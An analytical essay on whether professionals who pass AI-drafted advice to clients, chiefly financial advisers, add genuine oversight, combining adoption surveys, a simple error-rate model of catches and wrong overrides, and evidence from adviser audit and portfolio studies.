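# Does a human intermediary between an AI system and the end user add real oversight?

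## What the intermediary does, and what would count as oversight

Much of what AI systems produce reaches people through a professional. This *intermediary*, who may be a financial adviser, doctor, lawyer or consultant, receives the output, may change it, and passes it on under their own name. The *client* is the investor, patient, litigant or customer who acts on the advice or bears its consequences. Firms and regulators often treat the intermediary as a safeguard because they expect a trained person to notice when the machine is wrong, and sometimes that happens. *Oversight* here means checking by someone able and willing to change or stop a wrong output before it does harm, so a signature alone does not qualify.

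### One recommendation, from draft to purchase

In March 2026 the investment research company Morningstar added an AI assistant to the software it sells to US financial advisers. According to Morningstar (2026), the assistant can turn a client's account statements into a proposal inside the program the adviser already uses.

Suppose an adviser uses a tool of this kind for a client aged 61 with $250,000 in two old accounts. The client sends the statements. The tool extracts the holdings, compares them with a target mix of shares and bonds, and drafts a proposal to sell nine funds and buy four, with a page of reasons. The adviser reads it, approves it and sends it to the client on the firm's letterhead. The client signs and the trades go through.

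The adviser sees the statements, the draft and their own notes on the client, but usually not the funds the tool passed over. They will find a misread figure only if they reopen the statement and compare it with the draft. They can change almost anything in the draft, such as a fund or an amount, and they can phone the client with a question or discard the draft entirely. They cannot change the tool, so the same mistake may appear in another client's proposal. By signing, they state that the recommendation fits the client, but the signature does not show how long they spent checking it.

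Whether the adviser catches an error in the draft depends on the error. The tool might put $60,000 into shares when the client plans to spend it on a house in eight months. The tool had only the client's statements, but if the client mentioned the plan on the phone, the adviser who took the call is well placed to catch the mistake. The tool might also list the wrong annual charge for a fund, which anyone who spends two minutes with the fund's documents will find. But if the draft favours whichever funds did best over the past three years, a poor guide to the next three, an adviser who also believes in picking past winners will not catch it. This is a *shared blind spot*, an error the intermediary cannot catch because they hold the same mistaken belief that the output reflects.

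A second person may review the advice, but usually doesn't. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed more than 4,100 advice firms in 2025. The firms reported reviewing around 30% of files for initial and replacement advice and around 20% for ongoing advice, and some reviewed none for certain types of advice.

### How far advisers use AI

By May 2026, 51% of the 212 UK advisers surveyed by the asset manager Schroders had started using AI in their work, and another 24% planned to adopt it within a year (*Adviser surveys*, 2026). The commonly cited figure of 37%, reported in MoneyWeek's *AI in finance*, is out of date because it comes from Schroders' 2025 survey. The series began at 21% in November 2024, according to Financial Planning Today.

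The investment manager M&G gives a much higher figure for the UK, with roughly three-quarters of advisers using AI-enabled tools in their advice process. Much of the gap probably comes from what each question counts as use. The level looks higher in the United States. *Advisor AI use hits 80%, but client time still falls short* (Almazora, 2026) reports a July and August Morningstar survey of 501 advisers, in which 80% used AI in some form, up from 67% a year earlier.

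These totals are a poor measure of the chain described above, because so much of the use is meeting notes and emails. Fidelity (2026), which runs a platform for UK advisers, provides a better one. In its September study, 40% of advisers said their firm was using or implementing AI for suitability assessment and reporting, the work that justifies a recommendation to the client, up from 11% a year earlier. The figure was 62% at firms with six or more client-facing advisers and 24% at smaller ones. Some firms that are "implementing" AI presumably don't use it yet, so 40% is best read as an upper figure for actual use. For the US, InvestmentNews' *For most advisors, AI turns from threat to competitive necessity* (2026) covers a spring survey of 783 advisers by InspereX. Among those who had adopted AI, 56% reported efficiency gains in planning and proposal drafting.

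Advisers do not especially trust AI to recommend investments. Only 18% in the Morningstar survey rated it highly reliable for investment recommendations or portfolio decisions, and 23% in the InspereX survey said they could never delegate portfolio recommendations to it. This distrust may lead advisers to check AI output more carefully, but the surveys measure attitudes, and a busy adviser who distrusts a tool can still approve its draft without checking it. Advisers seem aware of this, as 61% of those M&G asked named over-reliance on AI at the expense of human judgement as the biggest risk. Formal procedures are mostly missing. Baxter's *Providers have 'clear role' to help advice firms with AI governance support* reports a survey of 200 advice professionals by the consultancy NextWealth, in which fewer than 5% of advisers had a full AI policy with guidelines and sign-off.

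### Two arrangements that look similar

Many people use AI for financial decisions without going through a professional. In a survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 countries, 49% had used AI to support savings or investment decisions in the previous six months (EY, *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings*, 2026). Clients who have an adviser do this too. In a survey of 175 UK advisers, 63% said clients were using AI independently in relation to their advice (reported in Jones, *Advisers say clients are using AI tools to support advice*, 2026). A client checking a chatbot's answer alone knows their own plans better than any adviser could and has every reason to want the answer right. But they usually lack the training to tell a bad answer from a good one, and no professional has vouched for the answer.

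An engineer who monitors an AI system watches error rates over thousands of outputs and can patch the system or shut it down, but knows nothing about this client's house purchase, whereas the intermediary knows about the purchase but sees one output at a time. In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Johann Laux, who studies the law of AI oversight there, describes the person supervising an AI agent that acts by itself as "on the loop", while a doctor who checks each recommendation is in the loop. Evidence about one of these roles may not apply to another.

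### Four conditions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has set out a definition that helps here. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) requires at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It reserves the word "effective" for oversight with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. For a professional standing between an AI system and a client, this comes down to four conditions:

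1. The intermediary can see the relevant facts.
2. The intermediary can recognise an error.
3. The intermediary has both the power and the motive to act on it.
4. The intermediary answers for the result.

Whether an adviser sees the facts depends partly on luck and partly on record-keeping. If a colleague took the call about the house and left no note, even the best-trained adviser in the firm would approve the draft.

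To recognise an error, a person must look for it as well as have the knowledge to spot it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. The EDPS describes how this can happen without a conscious decision to defer, because the output frames the choices and the person then chooses among them. An adviser who receives a draft with four funds tends to ask whether those four are acceptable, and may never consider alternatives. When someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS argues, the process is in effect automated, whoever makes the final decision. Experiments with professionals have measured how often this happens. Handing out training documents doesn't ensure that people will look for errors. Laux gives the example of an overseer who receives two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad.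 The organisation can record that it gave instruction, but it would have to test the overseer afterwards to learn whether the instruction worked.

People with plenty of expertise can still lack the power to change an outcome. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. A financial adviser normally does have the power to change a draft, but whether they have the motive is more doubtful. Checking takes time, and the FCA's typical adviser has 150 clients. Advisers may also fear looking foolish if they overrule the machine and it later proves right, which the EDPS lists among the reasons why operators leave outputs alone. An adviser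 may also have a *conflict of interest*, earning more from a recommendation that is worse for the client.

Accountability for the result is the easiest condition to arrange, since it takes only a signature and a rule. In guidance for UK advice firms, Fidelity says that using an outside AI provider does not transfer accountability to that provider. Liability helps somewhat, because a person who expects to be held responsible for errors has a reason to look for them. But it doesn't give that person the facts or skill needed to find them. An adviser who must approve forty drafts by the evening and cannot inspect the fund data behind them is accountable for all forty but will catch very few errors.

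The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and here a human absorbs the blame and protects the technology. Laux gives the example of two Boeing crashes in which the first reaction was to blame the pilots, until it became clear that an automated system had kept pushing the nose of the plane down. The pilots lacked an adequate account of what the system was doing and, in Laux's telling, had no chance of stopping it.

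### How advisers earn money, and what they owe the client

Financial advisers earn money mainly from commissions and fees. The supplier of a fund or insurance policy pays the adviser a *commission* when a client buys. The client pays a *fee* by the hour, as a flat sum or, very commonly, as a percentage of the money invested. *DRN 5862463*, a case file from the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, includes a typical percentage fee of 0.5% of the investment each year for ongoing advice, which the firm deducts from the investment. The UK banned commission on new retail investment advice at the end of 2012. The US allows it, and many American advisers take both commissions and fees.

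Commissions create a clear conflict of interest. If one fund pays the adviser 4% of the sum invested and an equally good one pays 1%, the adviser earns $7,500 more by putting the client's $250,000 in the first, with no benefit to the client. A percentage fee removes that incentive but leaves a smaller one to discourage withdrawals, since an adviser on 0.5% loses $300 a year when the client takes out $60,000 for the house.

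The legal duties come in roughly three strengths:

- *Suitability* requires a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation fits the client's aims, finances and tolerance for loss.
- A *best-interest* duty adds that advisers may not put their own interest ahead of the client's when they recommend something. US brokers have owed this to retail customers since 2020.
- A *fiduciary* duty is one of care and loyalty that runs through the whole relationship. US law imposes it on registered investment advisers.

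UK advisers must give suitable advice and also fall under the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The difference between the standards affects what an adviser has to catch. Suppose the AI's draft includes a fund that charges 0.9% a year when a near-identical one charges 0.1%. The expensive fund carries the right level of risk, so it might well pass a bare suitability test, but it is much harder to defend as being in the client's best interest. All these duties fall on people and firms. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) quotes one person saying, "There's no AI that is a fiduciary."

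### Why look at finance, and where the comparison is weak

Financial advice leaves records that let economists compare advisers' pay with their recommendations. An account shows what the client bought, when and at what price, and firms and regulators hold data on what the adviser earned from it. Researchers can also pose as clients, using a script and a portfolio with faults they chose beforehand, and record what the adviser does about those faults. This comes close to a direct test of whether advisers catch errors. Such tests are harder in other fields, such as medicine, where an actor can fake a headache but not a tumour. Investment returns are a noisy measure of the quality of advice, since bad advice sometimes makes money, so charges and diversification are often better guides.

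The main weakness is that a product supplier wants to make a sale, and an AI tool may have no such motive behind it. Sales pressure pushes errors towards products that cost more or pay the adviser more, so a careful adviser or regulator knows where to look. Generative models also make things up, and MoneyWeek describes these "hallucinations" as an inherent property of the technology. An invented fund charge might be too high or too low, and nobody gains from it. An adviser with nothing to gain from an error has no financial reason to let it pass, so evidence from conflicted advisers may be too pessimistic about AI. But errors with no motive behind them are harder to spot because they follow no predictable pattern. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

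The tool may not be neutral either. Morningstar also sells investment management, with about $378 billion under management or advice at the end of 2025. Nothing in its announcement suggests that the assistant favours the company's own services, but a firm could build a tool that did. In a Janus Henderson survey covered by PLANADVISER, 75% of investors cited biased or conflicted recommendations as a barrier to using AI in investing. If a firm does steer its tool's output towards its own products, the older evidence on sales pressure applies almost directly.

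The adviser also starts from a different position with an AI draft than with a supplier's brochure. An adviser reading a brochure knows that someone is trying to sell them something. An AI draft is already finished, addressed to the client and apparently reasoned through, so the adviser reviews a view instead of forming one. Studies of how advisers respond to commissions cannot measure how this change affects their attention.

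## How to calculate what the intermediary adds

An adviser who reviews an AI draft may correct a wrong one, but may also introduce errors into a right one. Whether clients get better advice depends on how often each happens. The simple calculation below uses illustrative round numbers, not data on real advisers.

### From the AI's error rate to the client's

Let e be the AI's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong. The *catch rate*, s, is the share of those errors that the intermediary finds and corrects. To catch an error, the intermediary has to check the output, find the error and then make the right correction. Suppose an adviser checks 60% of drafts, finds 60% of the errors in the drafts they check, and corrects 90% of the errors they find. Then:

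s = 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.324

None of the three inputs looks terrible, but together they mean that two-thirds of the errors get through. The first 60% must be the share of wrong drafts that the adviser checks. An adviser who checks the simple cases and approves the complicated ones unchecked might check 60% of all drafts but far fewer of those that contain errors.

A *wrong override* is a change that turns a correct output into a wrong one, for instance when an adviser swaps out a suitable fund because they misremember its charges. Let f be the share of correct outputs that the adviser spoils in this way, here 1%. The share of wrong advice that reaches the client is then:

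q = e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f

If an AI drafts advice for 1,000 clients and is wrong 10% of the time, the adviser corrects about 32 of the 100 wrong drafts and passes on 68. They also spoil 9 of the 900 correct drafts, so 77 clients (7.7%) get wrong advice, fewer than the 100 who would have got it without the adviser. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the same adviser corrects 3 of the 10 wrong drafts and spoils 10 of the 990 correct ones. Then 17 clients (1.7%) get wrong advice, more than the 10 who would have got it without the adviser.

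*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses the same accounting for yes-or-no decisions. A human reviewer improves on the AI only if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones, and a reviewer who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones never beats the AI on average. Overriding a wrong yes-or-no answer always produces the right one, but an adviser choosing among thousands of funds can replace one bad fund with another, so the calculation of s includes the 90%.

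### The break-even error rate

The adviser breaks even when the errors they correct equal the errors they introduce, so that es = (1 − e)f. Rearranged:

e/(1 − e) = f/s

With f at 0.01 and s at 0.324, the right-hand side is about 0.031, which corresponds to a break-even AI error rate of about 3%. This adviser helps on balance only if the AI is wrong more often than that. Below that rate, the same adviser, working with the same skill and care, does more harm than good because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct drafts to spoil.

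A high catch rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer improves accuracy. In an experiment with AI systems reviewing AI answers, *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that a model reviewing its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer but produced no significant gain in accuracy. It also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain. The self-review would have done real damage if the model revising the answers had followed it, but that model left 15 of the 18 wrongly rejected answers unchanged. The three it changed all became wrong.

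A firm that knows roughly how often its AI errs can use a rough test from Schoeffer and colleagues. If the AI is wrong on 10% of outputs, an adviser who changes the substance of more than 20% must be making things worse, because more than half of those changes are to outputs that were already correct. If the AI is wrong on 1% of outputs, the limit is 2%. Staying under the limit doesn't show that the adviser helps.

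In principle, a good reviewer could avoid the harm by making fewer changes as the AI improves. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem, in which people must tell a signal from noise. A more suspicious reviewer catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, so s and f tend to rise together. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for how strong the evidence should be before a reviewer makes a change. Suppose an adviser notices something odd in a draft, and a missed error is as bad as a wrong override. If the AI errs 10% of the time, the adviser should change the draft only if the oddity is at least 9 times as likely to appear in a wrong draft as in a right one. If the AI errs 1% of the time, it should be at least 99 times as likely. An adviser who adjusted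 perfectly would never do harm on balance, since they could always leave the draft alone. Advisers do harm when they don't demand stronger evidence as the AI improves, or don't know how accurate it is.

Experiments suggest that people often don't adjust well enough. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The combinations beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results where researchers had also measured the AI alone, the combinations did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Their 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found a shortfall of 0.23. The studies vary widely and cover many kinds of collaboration besides review, so they support the general pattern but can't be used to locate the break-even point for an adviser.

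What an intermediary adds will also differ from person to person. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large US city who could override an algorithm's advice on whether to release a defendant before trial. It compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The better and worse judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference seems to have been in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the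 better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. A financial adviser who knows about a client's planned house purchase has a similar advantage over an algorithm that doesn't, if they use the information well.

### More checking, and rarer errors

Asking the adviser to check every draft doesn't necessarily help. If they make wrong overrides only on drafts they check, then checking more raises s and f in the same proportion, and the break-even stays at about 3%. With every draft checked, s rises to 0.54 and f to about 1.7%. Wrong advice then falls from 7.7% to 6.1% with the weaker AI, but rises from 1.7% to 2.1% with the stronger one. The break-even falls only if the adviser gets better at telling right drafts from wrong ones.

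The calculation also holds s fixed as the AI improves, which probably overstates what the intermediary adds. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes this *prevalence effect* and warns that extra reviewers may not cancel it out, because working with the same rare events can lead them all to make the same mistakes. Reviewers may also become less motivated. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI errors become less frequent.

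If the AI is good enough, it may even make sense to stop checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to a missed error. In one example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 10 hours to undo if it gets through. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that level, the modeled worker responds to a better AI by checking less, so about 0.85% of all drafts still go out with an error, and the improvement saves time without making the work more accurate.

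### When some errors cost more than others

So far each wrong output has counted the same. If a missed AI error and a wrong override differ in cost, the break-even becomes:

e/(1 − e) = (f/s) × (cost of a wrong override ÷ cost of a missed AI error)

An AI error might put money saved for a house into shares, while the adviser's wrong overrides might mostly swap a good fund for a slightly more expensive one. If a missed error costs ten times as much as a wrong override, the break-even AI error rate falls from 3% to about 0.3%, and the adviser is worth having even with a very accurate AI. If a wrong override instead costs three times as much as a missed error, the break-even rate rises to about 8.5%.

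Some of the AI's errors also cost more than others. An adviser who fixes every misquoted charge but misses the house money could catch most of the errors and still prevent little of the loss. So s should measure the share of losses prevented rather than the share of errors caught.

Whether review is worthwhile also depends on its cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for items that a machine has read from a financial document. Human review is worth its cost only if the machine's chance of being right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that the item is still wrong after review, c is the cost of review and L is the loss from an error. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional tasks, put expert review of one piece of AI work at 109 minutes and $86 on average. Checking a short investment proposal would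 presumably take less. With c at $86 and r at 5%, reviewing an item that could lose the client $1,000 is worthwhile only if the machine's chance of being right is below about 86%. For a $10,000 loss, the threshold is about 94%. So a firm with limited time for checking should vary the cut-off with the loss an error in each draft could cause.

### Shared blind spots

Now suppose the adviser also believes half of the AI's errors, such as the preference for past winners, and so can't catch them. If they catch the other half at the same rate as before, s falls from 0.324 to 0.162 and the break-even rises from 3% to about 5.8%. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, 9.3% of clients now get wrong advice instead of 7.7%, which removes about 70% of the adviser's benefit.

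Testing the AI and the adviser separately and multiplying their error rates can understate how often both fail. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) analyses this problem in X-ray screening, where a computer highlights possible signs of breast cancer for a human reader. The chance that both miss a sign is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the cases that are hard for one also tend to be hard for the other. Suppose each misses 5% of signs on easy films and 35% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Each then misses 20% overall, so multiplying suggests that both miss 4%, but both actually miss 6.25%, even if neither influences the other.

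Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on forecasting and social-science questions. Instructing the model to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues asked paid online raters to judge 3,957 items, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three raters working without AI were right on 62.5% of all items. If their errors had been unrelated to the AI model's, they should have been right on about the same share of the items the model got wrong, but they were right on only 36.7%. When raters saw the model's candidate answers first, the figure fell to 20.6%, so seeing the output may lead people into errors they wouldn't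 otherwise make. These figures shouldn't go into the formula for a financial adviser, because the raters weren't professionals and the researchers had picked tasks that were hard for models. The study does give one reason to prefer a human checker to a second AI, which is that the correlation between the errors of two models was 0.60, against 0.41 between humans and a model.

### What the client gains

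Good advice is worth nothing to a client who ignores it. Let *uptake*, a, be the probability that the client follows the advice. Let G be the gain from following right advice and L the loss from following wrong advice, both compared with doing nothing. With C as the average cost of review, the value to the client is:

Value = a[(1 − q)G − qL] − C

This assumes the client pays for the review, as clients usually do through fees. Suppose G is $1,000, the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and clients follow 30% of the advice they get directly from the AI but 60% of what they get from an adviser. Each check costs $86, and the adviser from the first example checks 60% of drafts, so C is about $52.

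| Route to the client | Value if wrong advice costs $5,000 | Value if wrong advice costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight from the AI | $120 | −$30 |
| Through an adviser who checks nothing | $240 | −$60 |
| Through an adviser who checks 60% of drafts | $273 | $43 |

In the $5,000 column, an adviser who adds nothing but a name doubles the value to the client. Checking adds another $33 after its cost. So evidence that clients do better with an adviser doesn't show that the adviser catches errors. In the $10,000 column, the advice does harm on average, and the adviser's name doubles the harm. Advice helps on average only when the expression in square brackets is positive, which requires q to be below G/(G + L). That threshold is about 16.7% in the $5,000 column and 9.1% in the $10,000 column. Checking lowers q from 10% to 7.7%, just enough to make the riskier advice worth following.

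*Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) presents an economic model in which the benefit comes mainly from uptake. Trust in a manager makes an investment seem less risky to the client. Managers underperform the market on average after fees, yet clients prefer hiring one to investing on their own. When clients hold biased beliefs about returns, managers pander to those beliefs, which raises uptake of advice that may be poor.

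Sound advice can go to waste when few people take it up. Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012), in *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?*, studied about 8,000 customers of a German brokerage who were offered unbiased advice. Only about 5% accepted the offer, and they hardly followed the advice. Lowering q would have done little for these customers.

The value formula assumes that clients follow right and wrong advice equally often, which is a big simplification. For the adviser who checks nothing in the $10,000 column, the value rises from −$60 to $240 if clients still follow 60% of the right advice but only 30% of the wrong advice. If they follow 80% of the wrong advice instead, it falls to −$260. A client who remembers the house purchase may well refuse a proposal to put the money into shares. But a client who already believes in buying last year's winners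 may follow bad advice to do so more readily than good advice against it.

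## What financial advisers correct and what they pass on

Financial advisers dealt with many client mistakes before AI tools arrived, such as owning too much of one company's stock or wanting to buy whatever went up last year. How they respond to these mistakes is a reasonable guide to how they would treat the same ones in an AI draft. The comparison is imperfect because an adviser risks losing a client by criticising their portfolio, but doesn't take that risk when correcting an AI draft.

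### Planted mistakes

Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar (2010), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to advisers in the Boston area between April and August 2008. The auditors posed as clients with about $50,000 or $100,000 of retirement savings and made 284 visits. Most of the advisers worked for banks or retail investment firms and earned commission. The researchers randomly assigned each auditor one of four portfolios:

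- Past winners (103 visits): 30% of the money was in a single industry that had done well in 2007, and the auditor asked for help finding more like it.
- Company stock (62 visits): 30% was in shares of the auditor's supposed employer.
- Index funds (49 visits): the auditor held bonds and cheap funds that track the US stock market, a sound portfolio that lacked only foreign shares.
- Cash (70 visits): all the money was in a certificate of deposit, a fixed-term savings product.

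A good adviser would correct the portfolios with past winners or company stock and mostly leave the index funds alone. The advisers' pay gave them different incentives. They earn money by moving a client out of company stock, which also helps the client. But they also earn fees when a client keeps chasing past winners, and they earn very little from a client who stays in index funds.

The advisers recommended actively managed funds in 142 visits and index funds in 21. Managers of active funds pick the investments and charge more, and on average their funds return less than index funds. The advisers were 17 percentage points more likely to encourage auditors with past winners to continue than auditors with company stock, and 28 points more likely than auditors with index funds. They were 40 points more likely to discourage auditors with index funds than those with past winners.

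The paper doesn't report a rate for each portfolio, but combining these gaps with its overall averages gives rough estimates. Advisers argued against adding to the existing strategy in about 55% of visits where the portfolio held past winners, 65% where it held company stock and 95% where it held index funds. They corrected some of the planted mistakes, so the paper's conclusion that advisers encourage return chasing sounds a little too strong. But they objected most often to the index funds, which needed the least correction.

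The advisers' treatment of the index-fund clients comes closest here to a wrong override. They were more likely to react warmly at first to index funds than to past winners, but still recommended a change. Some may have suggested adding foreign shares, which would have been reasonable. But by the same rough arithmetic, they recommended active funds to about two-thirds of these clients. Mullainathan and colleagues put the extra cost of such a switch, at the same level of risk, at about 1% a year, which would reduce the client's final savings by around 13% over 15 years or 24% over 30. An adviser may feel obliged to suggest something new to someone who has come for help, and might leave a finished AI draft alone more often. Even so, the 1% rate of wrong overrides in the earlier example looks too low for advisers like these.

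The advisers may have held back on company stock to avoid insulting the client's employer, which Mullainathan and colleagues suggest would have damaged their credibility. Advisers reviewing an AI draft don't have that worry, so they might correct mistakes about company stock more readily.

The clients were no better able to notice bad advice. The auditors had studied the basics of investing and passed a test, yet in 200 of the 284 visits they said they would go back to the adviser with their own money. *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs* (Schoar, 2025) describes a later experiment in which people with little financial knowledge rated good and bad advice about equally, and either kind could sway them.

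The financial crisis forced the researchers to stop the Boston visits early, which left the groups uneven. Schoar also reports similar results for a larger sample of 456 visits in Boston and New York. Advisers recommended active funds in 50% of visits and index funds in 10%. The bias was stronger among brokers than among advisers with a fiduciary duty. Index funds have become much more popular since 2008, so advisers today may do better.

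### Advisers who follow their own advice

Evidence from Canada suggests that many advisers don't know what is good for their clients, although the audit's results would fit advisers who know and recommend what pays them instead. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, compared advisers' personal investments with those of their clients. The advisers traded frequently, chased returns and preferred expensive active funds with their own money too. After fees and an adjustment for risk, their returns were about 3 percentage points a year below a benchmark, similar to their clients'.

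The 2016 working paper by Linnainmaa and colleagues covers 4,733 advisers and 565,780 clients at three firms between 1999 and 2013. Index funds and similar passive funds made up 1.4% of the average client's portfolio and 1.1% of the average adviser's. When an adviser bought a fund for the first time, there was a 39% chance that at least one of their clients also bought it for the first time that month. For the clients of a randomly chosen other adviser, the chance was 2–4%.

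Advisers probably don't hold bad funds just to persuade clients to buy them. The researchers followed advisers who left the industry and no longer had clients to persuade. These former advisers chased returns somewhat less, but they still bought active funds, and their funds were about as expensive as before compared with others of the same type. The researchers also calculated what advisers would have earned by holding exact copies of their clients' portfolios, which would have been the most persuasive choice. The copies would have returned about 1.1 percentage points a year more than the advisers' actual holdings, so advisers who only wanted to persuade clients would have had little reason to hold what they did.

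Advisers received commission on their own purchases, which made expensive funds cheaper for them than for clients. But they still did badly in the comparison of returns, which already includes this commission.

Advisers also passed their habits on to clients. When an adviser died, retired or quit, their clients moved to a new adviser. On average, a client's return chasing shifted about 30% of the way from the old adviser's usual level to the new one's. A client's own taste for past winners can't easily explain this shift, since the client was the same person before and after.

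Rules on honesty and pay would therefore fix only part of the problem. An adviser who charges a flat fee and owes the client complete loyalty can still recommend an expensive active fund in good faith, because they would buy it themselves. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest screening or educating advisers instead, but expect this to be hard because people who doubt the value of active management are less likely to become advisers.

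Self-interest may still matter indirectly. An adviser who earns a living from active funds probably hears the case for them often and has little reason to look for the case against. If so, changing how advisers earn money might slowly change what they believe, though the Canadian data can't test this. Experiments that vary pay directly, including audits of Indian insurance agents, are better evidence of what commissions do.

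For someone reviewing AI output, a mistaken belief is in one respect worse than a conflict of interest. A better incentive could persuade a conflicted adviser to reject a fund they know is bad, but it won't help an adviser who thinks the fund is good.

### Tailoring, and what clients get from it

Knowledge of the client is supposed to be the human adviser's main advantage. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, tested how much advisers use it, with records on more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients at four Canadian firms. Advisers did pay attention to risk tolerance, as clients who reported the lowest tolerance held about 40% of their portfolio in risky assets and those who reported the highest held 80%. But all the recorded facts about clients, including age, income, occupation and investment horizon, explained only 13% of the variation in how much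 risk they took. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 32%.

Where the researchers could see the adviser's own portfolio, it was the strongest predictor of the client's. Some advisers seem to assume that their clients share their tastes. Advisers also failed to tailor some portfolios to the client's circumstances. For example, people who work in finance tend to lose income when the stock market falls, which is a reason to own fewer shares, but they held slightly more than other clients.

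Some tailoring will not show up in these records. An adviser who keeps a client's money in cash because of a planned house purchase would appear in the data to be ignoring the client's risk tolerance. Such cases could account for part of the 68% of variation that neither client nor adviser explains, but they can't easily account for the influence of the adviser's own portfolio.

Advisers do clearly benefit their clients in one way, by getting them to invest. In 2001 Canada introduced stricter registration rules for many advisers outside Quebec, and households in the affected provinces became about 10% less likely to use an adviser. Foerster and colleagues compared these households with those in Quebec and estimated that having an adviser raised the proportion of a household's portfolio in risky assets by 30 percentage points. If shares return 6 percentage points a year more than safe assets,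 that adds 1.8 percentage points a year to the household's expected return.

Clients pay most of this gain in extra fees. The average client paid 2.7% a year, about 1.7 percentage points more than for a lifecycle fund, which sets the mix of shares and bonds automatically by age. On $250,000, the household would gain an expected $4,500 a year from the extra risk but pay $4,250 of it in extra fees, leaving $250, which is too little to justify a riskier portfolio.

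"Money Doctors", by Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, makes the best case for paying an adviser who recommends mediocre funds. If only a trusted adviser can persuade a nervous client to move money out of a savings account, even a mediocre fund may be an improvement, and it is unfair to compare it with a lifecycle fund that the client would never have bought alone. But an adviser can reassure the client without reading the AI's draft.

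### How AI advice compares

In *Financial advice behavior*, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) make the most direct comparison of advisers and language models. They described ten fictional wealthy clients to 190 private-banking advisers, and later to GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite. For each client, the adviser or model chose one of seven portfolios, numbered from safest to riskiest. The advisers' average choice was 3.68. The models chose safer portfolios, by 0.19 to 1.15 steps depending on the model and prompt.

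Advisers who took more risk with their own money were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios. GPT-4o showed essentially no such pattern. Gemini showed it when the prompt described a particular adviser and their personal investments, even though the prompt also said to disregard them. The pattern disappeared when the researchers removed the description. Software that has learned an adviser's preferences might likewise produce drafts that the adviser finds convincing because they reflect those preferences.

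The published version tested nine models. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most were too cautious, but some newer ones recommended more risk than the advisers did, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers. With the most cautious model, £100,000 would grow to about £189,100 in 20 years, compared with £230,700 with the average adviser's choice. A 1% annual fee would cut the adviser's figure to £190,300. So if an adviser corrected this model's excess caution, the fee would take nearly all of the client's gain.

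In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 US adults write requests for advice on saving and investing. They gave the requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated the lives of people who followed its recommendations every year from age 22 to 89. The advice was better than what most of the adults were doing. In the simulations, people held most of their risky money in diversified stock funds, reduced their share in stocks after about age 45, and built up emergency savings early. Newer and competing models gave similar results.

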